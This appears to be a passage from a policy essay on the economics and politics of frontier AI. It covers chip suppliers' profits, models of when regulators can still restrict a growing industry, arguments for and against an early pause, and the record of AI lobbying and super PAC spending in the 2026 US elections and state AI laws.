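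Goldstein and Salib also argue that a little market power may be useful. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly because few people would pay for research if others could copy the results immediately. A short period of high prices gives AI developers the same incentive, and Goldstein and Salib warn that regulating prices now could make AI worse and more expensive later. They describe a possible future in which developers have no monopoly power and very thin margins, but enough revenue to make profits that are large by today's standards.

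This suggests that competition has a limit. If firm A expected a lead of only one month, it wouldn't spend $5 billion on its next model. Companies that depend on AI sales would cut research or close, and the survivors could raise their prices. The main exceptions would be companies that don't need AI to pay for itself, such as Google, Meta, and Chinese developers backed by their government or a larger parent company. They could keep prices low for years.

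The OECD finds lively competition among developers but expects the risks to competition to grow. The number of companies making language models rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Far fewer companies supply the chips and data centres they rely on. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics processors used in AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The OECD also warns that AI which improves itself could give one developer a lasting lead. Such a lead would undermine Goldstein and Salib's argument, especially if the developer kept its best model for its own researchers, because competitors could not distil a model they had no access to.

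The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, believes a few firms have arranged the market so that they profit whatever happens. If compute stays scarce, Amazon, Microsoft and Google can charge more for it. If models become cheap to run, people will use more AI, and these companies will sell it through software their customers already have. They also gain from their investments in the developers they supply. When Nvidia's share price fell nearly 17% in one day in January 2025 because of DeepSeek's success, shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

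Parts of this argument look weaker now. The institute said there was little market demand for AI and doubted that OpenAI could make much money from ChatGPT's users. Since then, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI without an office suite, a search engine or a social network to sell through, so control of distribution has mattered less than the institute expected. Its claim about the cloud companies has held up better, because OpenAI and Anthropic both pay much of their revenue to those companies.

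### How much of the profit goes to suppliers

Anthropic spent more than half of its third-quarter revenue on compute. Part of that money covered its suppliers' costs, and the rest was their profit. When chips are scarce, as they were that quarter, suppliers can charge more and keep some of the gain from strong demand for Claude.

Nvidia has profited most. In its latest quarter it had revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is a net margin of 56%. Its profit that quarter was more than twice the combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and more than three times the annual profit a developer would need to count as highly profitable.

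Nvidia can charge so much because its customers have few alternatives and all want chips at the same time. Google's chips are the most serious challenge, and Anthropic has already ordered them on a very large scale. More competition among chipmakers would lower the cost of training and inference. But if all developers got cheaper chips, competition could force them to pass the savings on to customers, as it has when AI became cheaper for other reasons.

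Suppliers can't keep earning this much unless someone eventually pays for what the chips produce. If developers fail to make money, they and their investors will order fewer chips, and Nvidia's profits will fall. Compute would then become cheaper, but Anthropic has already agreed to buy so much of it under long contracts that it would benefit less than a new competitor.

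## The argument that restriction gets harder as the industry grows

Anthropic's suppliers, lenders and shareholders would lose money if governments limited how powerful its next models could be. As the industry grows, more people will have a financial reason to oppose such limits, and a rule that could pass today may be impossible to pass later. Passing the rule early would avoid some of that opposition, but lawmakers would have to write it before anyone knows what it should require.

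Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the problem as a race between policymakers and a new interest group, the AI industry. Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, thinks people learn what a new technology does mostly by using it. Laboratory tests can show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but not what happens to hospitals when most patients ask a chatbot first. Regulators therefore can't tell which rules the industry needs until it has grown. But growth also gives the industry political strength, so by the time regulators know which rules are right, the industry may be able to block them or rewrite them in its own favour.

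Regulators could try to learn faster by asking the companies, which know their own models best. Callander cites his work with Li, which finds that policymakers struggle to get this information from firms that hope to profit from AI, especially when the market is more competitive. So competition among AI developers, which may reduce their profits, could also keep regulators ignorant for longer.

### Where the industry's power comes from

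Politicians need votes, so they pay most attention to people whose votes depend on a particular issue. Most voters may want limits on AI, but politicians can ignore them if few would change their vote over it. Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson, who advised anyone predicting a political outcome to look more at the organised groups on each side than at opinion polls.

In Callander's account, such a group draws its power from numbers, message, money and coverage. Numbers are the votes of people in the industry and in the businesses that supply it or build on it. AI developers employ few people for their size, but building data centres employs many more. Message is public sympathy for the industry. Money can pay for advertising and campaigns. Coverage is how the votes are spread across the electoral system. Each American state elects two senators, so an industry with 50,000 jobs in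 California employs constituents of only two senators, while one with 5,000 jobs in each of ten states employs constituents of twenty. AI researchers mostly work around San Francisco, but companies can put data centres almost anywhere with enough land and electricity.

A company can be rich without having much of the other three. It can also have money to spend on politics without making a profit. OpenAI still makes large losses, but investors keep funding it. Callander bases his warning on the cryptocurrency industry, which used the enormous market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political donor in the 2024 American elections. Profit would mainly make this kind of power last longer, because a profitable company can keep spending after investors lose interest.

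Callander also expects politics to narrow the range of technical approaches. The first companies to succeed in the market are the first to gain political influence. If a newcomer threatens them with a better approach, they can lobby for standards that suit their own. Newcomers who expect this have a reason to copy the leaders' approach, so that no standard can shut them out. The industry may then settle on whichever approach it happened to try first. There is at least some benefit when companies stick with a method because practice has made them good at it, but Callander sees none when lobbying is the cause.

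For AI, this could mean safety standards that only very large language models can meet, even if someone finds a smaller kind of system that is easier to understand and control. Restricting large models would then be more disruptive, because customers would have no alternative.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that governments can control a technology early in its life but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car (Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen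 the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the harm, change had become difficult.

Collingridge attributed this difficulty to technologies becoming dependent on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Callander's explanation is political, and it fits limits on future AI better. Hospitals and banks can't depend on a model that nobody has built, so a cap on new models would disrupt them much less than a ban on existing ones. The people hurt immediately would be those who have invested in the next model, and they can lobby against the cap.

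Collingridge advised governments and companies to prefer decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected much of his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. A system of many small units leaves more choices than a system of a few huge units that need expensive, specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI is moving towards the second kind of system, with enormous data centres and contracts that in Anthropic's case run until 2045.

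Croy objects to this advice because flexibility costs money, and people who can't predict a harm can't know how much flexibility to pay for. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because knowledge is a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. Regulators know far more about AI now than they did when ChatGPT appeared, and may be able to write a useful rule long before they know enough to write the best one.

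### An invented example

A small example shows when regulators lose Callander's race.

**Assumptions: an industry's output is 1 in its first year. Regulators know the right rule once total output over all years reaches 15. Legislators can pass it only while annual output is below 6.**

| Year | Output if it doubles yearly | Total so far | Output if it grows 25% yearly | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
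| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 32 | 63 | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 64 | 127 | 3.8 | 15.1 |

If output doubles every year, regulators know the rule in year four, but output is already 8 and they are too late. If output grows by 25% a year, they don't know the rule until year seven, but output is then only about 3.8, and legislators have until the end of year nine to act. With slower growth, regulators learn the rule three years later but can still act in time, because the industry is smaller when they learn it.

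If output is multiplied by g each year, it is about (1 + 15 × (g − 1)) / g when regulators learn the rule. Ignoring the jumps from one year to the next, this is below 6 as long as output grows by less than about 56% a year. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, but the 56% comes from made-up numbers, so it can't show whether AI regulators are already too late.

The result depends mainly on how the political limit of 6 compares with 15, the upper limit on output in the formula. If legislators could pass the rule at any output below 15, they would always be in time, however fast the industry grew. The example also assumes that regulators learn only from use. If laboratory tests revealed which rule was needed in year three, output would be 4, and even the fast-growing industry would still be weak enough to regulate.

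The political limit could also move. Suppose experience of AI's harms makes voters more willing to act, and the limit rises by 11% a year. In year four the limit is about 8.2 and output is 8, so the rule can now pass even though the industry has been doubling, which reverses the earlier result. But legislators would have to act that year, because by the next one output is 16 and the limit is only about 9.

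Finally, the example has a single right rule that never changes. But AI changes quickly, so regulators may need a new rule for each generation of models, and they would face a larger industry each time.

### When economists would regulate

Callander builds on economic models of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and a more capable technology will do more damage. Nobody knows at first whether the danger is real, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely that it is.

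A sector should switch when

G > μ × λ × η × L

Here G is the extra output from switching this year, μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is dangerous, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is what it would lose by being stuck. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. Their product is 0.5%, so a sector should switch only if a year's gain exceeds 0.5% of the possible loss. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8% and the threshold to about 0.2%. Sectors should therefore switch slowly at first and faster later.

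The old technology in the example grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. Faster growth justifies more caution because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous gains ahead. The second reason depends heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which future gains lose value compared with present ones, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4%. As the new technology's growth rate approaches 4%, the right amount of adoption falls towards zero. A government that cared less about the distant future would wait less. If the disaster would do less damage than the technology does good, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt faster.

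Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that wider use makes any harm more likely to be discovered. He doubts that laboratory testing, which works well for drugs, can show how people will change their behaviour in response to AI. AI may make schoolwork harder to assess and discourage some students while giving others a personal tutor, and a test of the software alone wouldn't show which effect was larger.

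To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. Full use in the first period shows for certain whether it is harmful. The table gives the best choice for the first period in Gans's model, ignoring discounting.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody learns from use | If use reveals harm and government can reverse it | If use reveals harm but government can't reverse it |
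|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full use | Full use | About two-thirds of full use |
| 30% | No use | Full use | No use |

If AI has a 30% chance of being harmful, full use loses 0.2 on average in the first period. The government then stops AI if it has proved harmful and otherwise lets it continue, which gives a 70% chance of a benefit of 1 in the second period. Full use therefore gains 0.5 on average over the two periods. If the government can't stop harmful AI, full use loses 0.4 on average.

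Gans leaves the concentration of political power out of his model. Callander adds it, so that a government's ability to reverse course shrinks as the industry grows. At a 30% risk, a government that expects it can withdraw AI later should allow full use. But if the industry then becomes strong enough to prevent the withdrawal, the government should not have allowed full use.

Limited trials might avoid the problem. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either release an AI system at once or run a limited trial first, then release or withdraw it based on the results. They find that taxes on harm work less well, because people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. A trial would leave the industry with fewer customers to mobilise against a ban. But it could miss harms that appear only when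 millions of people use a system, and the regulator would still need the political strength to withdraw a product that had cost billions to develop.

These models are about how widely people should use AI, not how powerful AI systems should be allowed to become. Watching people use today's coding assistants may reveal little about a future model that can do AI research by itself. The need to learn from use is therefore a good argument against banning current products, but a weaker one against capping how powerful future models can be.

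### The case for pausing soon

Some people fear that very powerful AI could escape human control and kill enormous numbers of people. Many of them want governments to pause AI development eventually, but not yet. Others want a pause as soon as possible, because they think a later pause would come too late or that the right moment for it would be impossible to recognise.

Their most practical argument is that stopping AI development takes time. Lawmakers have to agree that the danger is real, governments have to negotiate with one another, and someone has to work out how to check that no data centre is training a forbidden model, while development continues. If this took two years from December 2026, the pause would begin in December 2028, nine months after OpenAI's March 2028 target date for an automated AI researcher.

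The American government could probably order a handful of companies to stop within days, but foreign developers would carry on, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. Without new American models to copy, Chinese developers might take longer than that to catch up, but a pause in one country would still buy only limited time. A lasting pause would need an international agreement, which is the slowest part to arrange.

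Supporters of an early pause also worry that if human-level AI could do most paid work, it might bring in trillions of dollars a year, and its owners would fight hard to keep that income. It would also speed up AI research, so a small group with one good model might do work that now takes a large company, and inspectors would find such a group much harder to catch. A company deciding for itself whether to stop would be sure to lose income if it did, while continuing would only risk a disaster. Its managers would therefore be under great pressure to believe that the disaster was unlikely.

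A stronger claim is that the cost of stopping grows exponentially. In 2023, a halt would have hurt a few companies and their investors. Since then, the largest American technology companies have invested heavily in data centres, and many ordinary savers now own shares whose price depends on AI.

A restriction could cost less than the amount invested, though. A limit on new models would leave existing ones running, and it could even save developers money. Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion on compute for training and research in the third quarter of 2026. If a worldwide limit had halved that spending without driving away customers, the company's $567 million loss would have become a profit of about $2.7 billion. Anthropic couldn't have saved that much so quickly, because it can't cancel many of its compute contracts.

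Shareholders would probably lose much more from a limit than the company would save. Anthropic's value of about $1.4 trillion is based mostly on expected profits, some of which depend on better models. If a limit halved those expected profits, shareholders would lose about $700 billion, even though Anthropic has not yet reported a profitable year. Resistance to a restriction can therefore become very strong before a company earns the profits investors expect.

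The cost of a restriction need not keep growing, either. If investors lost faith in AI and the companies' shares fell, a restriction would destroy less wealth than it would today. Governments might still hesitate to add to the industry's troubles, but the companies would have less money to fight a restriction.

### What governments might gain by waiting

During a later pause, researchers would have better AI to help them make AI safe, and they could study systems more like the ones they fear. A year's pause in 2028 might therefore produce more safety research than one in 2027.

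To get this benefit, governments would have to recognise the last safe model and stop before anyone built the next. The same AI would help researchers build more powerful systems, and it might be better at that, because gains in test scores are easier to measure than gains in safety. A late pause could forbid that use while allowing safety work, but so could an early one. Current models can already help, as OpenAI's heavy use of agents in its own research suggests. Waiting would therefore gain only the extra help that later models could give, which would have to be worth the risk of stopping too late.

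An early rule might also restrict the wrong thing. Suppose a government capped the compute a developer could use to train a model. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as the cost of training may, then after two years a developer could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the compute, and a fixed cap would no longer prevent it. A law could let officials lower the cap as methods improve. Such a law would protect people in the meantime, and legislators who waited would probably face the same difficulty, since AI isn't likely to start changing more slowly.

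Rules can also outlast their usefulness. People blame a safety agency for accidents but seldom for the benefits its rules prevented, so it has reason to keep a restriction that no longer helps. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports the view that excessive regulation of nuclear power has led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from continued air pollution. Someone who fears that an industry will become too strong to regulate should also consider the risk that its regulator might gain enough power to resist being removed.

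Bullock (2026) recommends a middle course between leaving the industry alone and requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. Governments should avoid over-regulation in the short term while building up their ability to act later. That reduces the risk of writing a bad rule now. But a government with excellent inspectors could still lose the race Callander describes, because it may know which rule to pass but no longer have the votes to pass it.

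People also disagree about whether a pause would use up political support or create it. If governments paused AI in 2027 and nothing terrible followed, voters might decide that the danger was imaginary and refuse a second pause when it mattered more. Supporters of an early pause expect it to make a second one easier, because the inspectors and agreements would already be in place and voters who had seen governments control AI once would believe they could do it again. These supporters think the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless to affect it.

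The COVID-19 pandemic may show how an emergency can give governments practice while reducing public support for later restrictions. Governments learned how to develop vaccines quickly, but many people came out of the lockdowns less willing to accept such measures again. A limit on training would be much less intrusive than a lockdown, since people could keep using the AI they had. A backlash would more likely come from falling share prices and lost construction jobs. Governments could reduce that risk, and still get much of the practice, by setting up inspections and negotiating the terms of a pause before deciding whether to begin one.

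### Friends and enemies

Callander's race is hardest to win if growth brings the industry more political friends than enemies. Growth would probably give the industry more money than its opponents, but it is doubtful that it would also bring more supporters or a more persuasive message. If AI did 5% of all paid work, as in the earlier example of a $600 billion industry, the American share of that work would equal about 8 million jobs. Not all of those workers would become unemployed, but those who did would far outnumber the staff of the AI developers. They would have votes, as would the families and neighbours who sympathised with them.

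Olson's work is a reason not to rely too heavily on those votes. Clerks who lose their jobs at thousands of different employers are much harder to organise than a few large companies. The workers' numbers would matter most where they already had unions, or where a politician made AI a central election issue.

A frightening accident could raise support for a restriction faster than lobbying could reduce it. Waiting for one is risky, because the first clear sign of danger might be an irreversible disaster. Developers are also likely to see trouble before regulators do, and Callander's work with Li suggests that they won't readily share what they know. Even a visible accident might lead only to a narrow rule. If a model helped criminals attack a bank, legislators might restrict hacking tools but not the general abilities of new models.

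An international limit on AI would probably take years to arrange, while the companies hope to automate their own research within two years. This argument from delay is stronger than the claim that resistance always grows, because it doesn't depend on forecasts of profits or public opinion. Even someone who doubts that governments know enough to impose a limit yet has good reason to start preparing now.

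How much harder profits would make it to restrict AI depends on how the companies earn them. A company that sells programmers a tool they like gains both income and customers who may defend it. A company that sells AI to replace workers could earn far more, but it would make enemies in almost every electoral district.

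## What the industry's political influence has achieved so far

AI companies and their investors spent more on American politics in 2026 than ever before, but they did not get the national law overriding state AI rules that many of them most wanted. Most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost in November. The industry had more success getting state laws weakened or vetoed, although the governors involved had reasons of their own. The United States is the best place to measure this influence, because the largest developers are there and federal law requires lobbyists and political committees to report their spending.

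### Lobbying in Washington

In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic about $720,000, Nvidia $640,000 and Meta more than $24 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become much more active. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Millions of dollars | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
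|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Google | 4.13 | 3.57 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The first-quarter figures come from Fortune (2026) and, for OpenAI, from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Nvidia spent $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter, less than Anthropic, as The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports.

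Meta's lobbying spending barely rose, from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million a year later (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Meta and Google also lobby on child safety, privacy and many other subjects, so only part of their spending concerns AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO. By its count, they have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. These totals are higher than the companies' own quarterly figures imply, perhaps because they include reports from outside lobbying firms. Such firms earned almost $130 million from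 AI work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

These are small sums for the companies. Anthropic's lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026 equalled about 22 minutes of its revenue in that quarter. A company doesn't need to be profitable to afford lobbying on this scale, and a large profit wouldn't make it noticeably easier.

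### Two networks with opposite aims

Much more money went into elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. It raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to election filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. About 93% of the money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. In April 2026 the network announced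 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference probably includes money held by an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It had spent $23.3 million on 14 races by late October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, which aims to oppose federal efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's staff and executives personally gave the super PACs about $3.2 million, including $1 million from Amodei.

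Meta also has its own political committees. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), counted $1.9 million from them by June 22.

In 2025 Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, predicted that Leading the Future would soon dominate Congress as the cryptocurrency industry had. In a thread on AI lobbying, Eth argued that politicians follow donors on issues that decide few votes, which then included AI. A donor can therefore punish a politician for supporting AI rules with advertisements about inflation or immigration rather than AI. If enough politicians fear such attacks, the donor may not have to pay for many of them.

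Leading the Future used this method in the Illinois primaries in March 2026. AI and crypto groups ran advertisements that promised to fight Trump and only occasionally mentioned their own industries, according to Fortune (2026). But candidates and voters noticed who was paying, and the spending itself became an issue.

### The New York primary

The most expensive test of Eth's prediction was the Democratic primary of June 23, 2026, in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former computer engineer, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law setting safety requirements for frontier developers. Leading the Future targeted him in November 2025 and spent the next seven months trying to keep him out of Congress.

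AI groups on both sides spent more than $27 million on the race. The split below combines Citation Needed's totals for the two main networks with the overall figures in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

| Who spent | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | About $8.2 million |
| Public First | For Bores | $13.2 million |
| Other groups with ties to Anthropic | For Bores | About $6 million |

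Other reports put Public First's share at about $15 million, which would leave less for the other groups. Including money from non-AI sources, outside spending passed $40 million, according to Sataua. Only one House primary had ever cost more, according to figures from the AdImpact database in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

Bores came second with 35.0% of the vote, behind Micah Lasher with 39.1%. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but Lasher had other advantages. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen him as his successor, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports. The attacks also made Bores famous and drew more than twice as much AI money to his side as Leading the Future spent against him.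 Nobody knows whether he would have done better or worse if the network had ignored him.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concludes that the result was neither a simple victory for the industry's money nor a sign that future candidates would avoid the subject.

The attack could still have deterred other legislators from regulating AI. Before the vote, Bores said the spending would do so, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). This effect is hard to measure because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record of why. But the campaign also had a downside for its backers. Brad Carson, who helps run Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" in a news report that Encode AI republished. He argued that pressure from his side had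 led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson had an obvious reason to present the defeat as a success, although Gizmodo also reported that OpenAI had distanced itself from Brockman's donations.

### The November elections

After the New York vote, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still waiting for their elections, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Yet Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections. Both can be true if most of the winners would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how a super PAC can raise its win rate by spending small amounts to support candidates who are almost certain to win, which also puts it on good terms with people who will soon be in office.

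Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash on October 26, about a week before the election.

The industry's super PACs made their largest investment in a close race in South Carolina, where they spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The super PACs also spent about $590,000 on the Republican candidate in Montana's 1st district, who lost.

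Public First did not do much better in close races. In Florida's 25th district, its Republican arm spent $857,000 on Scott Singer, and Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. White (2026) finds in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that AI and crypto committees, counted together, were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. Most of that money came from crypto, so the count is weaker evidence about AI.

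Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had held for many years, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

Republican losses in the 2026 midterms are weak evidence that voters punished politicians for supporting AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had voting records and statements favourable to AI. That would be stronger evidence if few of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, but Newsweek doesn't give that share. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in a campaign that was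 also about Trump, the cost of living and corruption. Many Republicans in close districts would have lost whatever they thought of AI.

The ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted directly on data centres. They show that opposition can decide votes, at least when a company wants to build nearby. The same voters wouldn't necessarily support a limit on how powerful a model may be, since that wouldn't affect their electricity bills or the view from their homes.

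In October, before any of these results, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What happened to the rules

The industry's main federal goal has been preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Many developers and investors dislike having different rules in each state. Critics suspect they would accept weak national rules, or none, as long as states couldn't make their own.

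In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the freeze. Republican leaders tried again later that year to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

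But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a version of the RAISE Act later that month. California had passed a similar law in September. Trump was still pressing Congress for a national framework in August 2026, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026), and Leading the Future was still campaigning for one in November.

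The states' laws were weaker than the bills first proposed. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. The final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, dropped this ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It mainly requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024 and signed a law based on disclosure a year later.

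So in both states, the industry's opponents won rules on disclosure but lost the provision that could have kept a model off the market. Technology companies had lobbied against both bans, and this probably mattered. But Newsom also objected that the 2024 bill regulated models by size, regardless of how they were used, and Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's. Both governors also had reason to protect an important source of jobs and taxes, which is itself a form of industry influence.

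The strongest action against a frontier developer came from the federal government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which had to take its models offline and negotiate. The order came even though Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than ever and was about to finish its first profitable quarter. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the following quarter, so the interruption did no lasting damage to sales. OpenAI also faced government delays in releasing its latest model, according to *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*.

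| What parts of the industry wanted | What happened | Evidence that the industry caused it |
|---|---|---|
| A national law overriding state AI laws | The Senate rejected a freeze, and the campaign for a law continued | None needed, because the goal was not met |
| Presidential action against state laws | The December 2025 order | Investors in AI had asked for such action, but Trump also wanted it |
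| No state power to keep models off the market | A veto in California and a weaker law in New York | Fairly good, though both governors gave other reasons |
| Bores kept out of Congress | He lost by about four points | Weak, because the winner had other advantages |
| Freedom to release new models | Federal controls on Anthropic and delays for OpenAI | None needed, because the goal was not met |

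The table leaves out bills that never came to a vote. POGO, citing the American Action Forum, counted at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. Lobbyists may have stopped some of these, but most bills fail in any Congress, so a bill's failure is poor evidence of lobbying unless someone involved explains what happened.

### When a company is too big to fail

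A company can also gain political power because other people depend on it. If its failure would ruin suppliers and savers, politicians may protect it even if it hasn't donated to their campaigns. OpenAI came close to saying this openly in November 2025, when its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that the government might provide a "backstop". A backstop is a promise to cover some of the losses if a borrower can't pay, so lenders will accept a lower interest rate.

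David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that the government would not bail out AI companies, and Altman also rejected the idea within days. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the episode hurt OpenAI because the company gained more from people believing it would be rescued than it would from a rescue. The belief reassured investors and data-centre partners. It also gave politicians a reason to keep helping the industry with permits, energy and copyright, since they would not want to preside over a crash. Once Friar had publicly mentioned a backstop, the government had to rule it out, and critics began to suspect that OpenAI's more ordinary requests were also attempts to get a bailout.

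Leicht traces the belief to the stock market's dependence on AI, OpenAI's many deals with companies and foreign governments, and the growing usefulness of AI to the economy and national security. In late 2025, seven large technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The five largest expected to invest $660 billion in 2026, equal to about 2% of American output, although they spend some of it abroad.

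The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. That figure overstates how much the economy depends on this investment, because American companies import much of the equipment and, as Furman noted, other investment would have replaced some of the spending without the AI boom.

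The government also depends on AI companies as a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division. But the department can buy from all four, so it would lose little if one failed. It can also threaten to stop buying from any of them.

Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely. Governments rescue companies to save jobs or something strategically vital, and a high share price is not enough. The carmakers that the United States rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, an important state in elections. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, where election results are rarely in doubt. It could claim to be strategically vital, as Lockheed was when the government rescued it in 1971. But fewer people would believe that the technology was so important if AI companies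 had just missed their revenue forecasts.

He also points out that other companies could use OpenAI's chips and staff if it failed, whereas a closed car factory is hard to use for anything else. And AI was already so unpopular that voters might punish a politician who rescued an AI company. Leicht expected the midterms to provide evidence on this, and the votes on data centres support his view.

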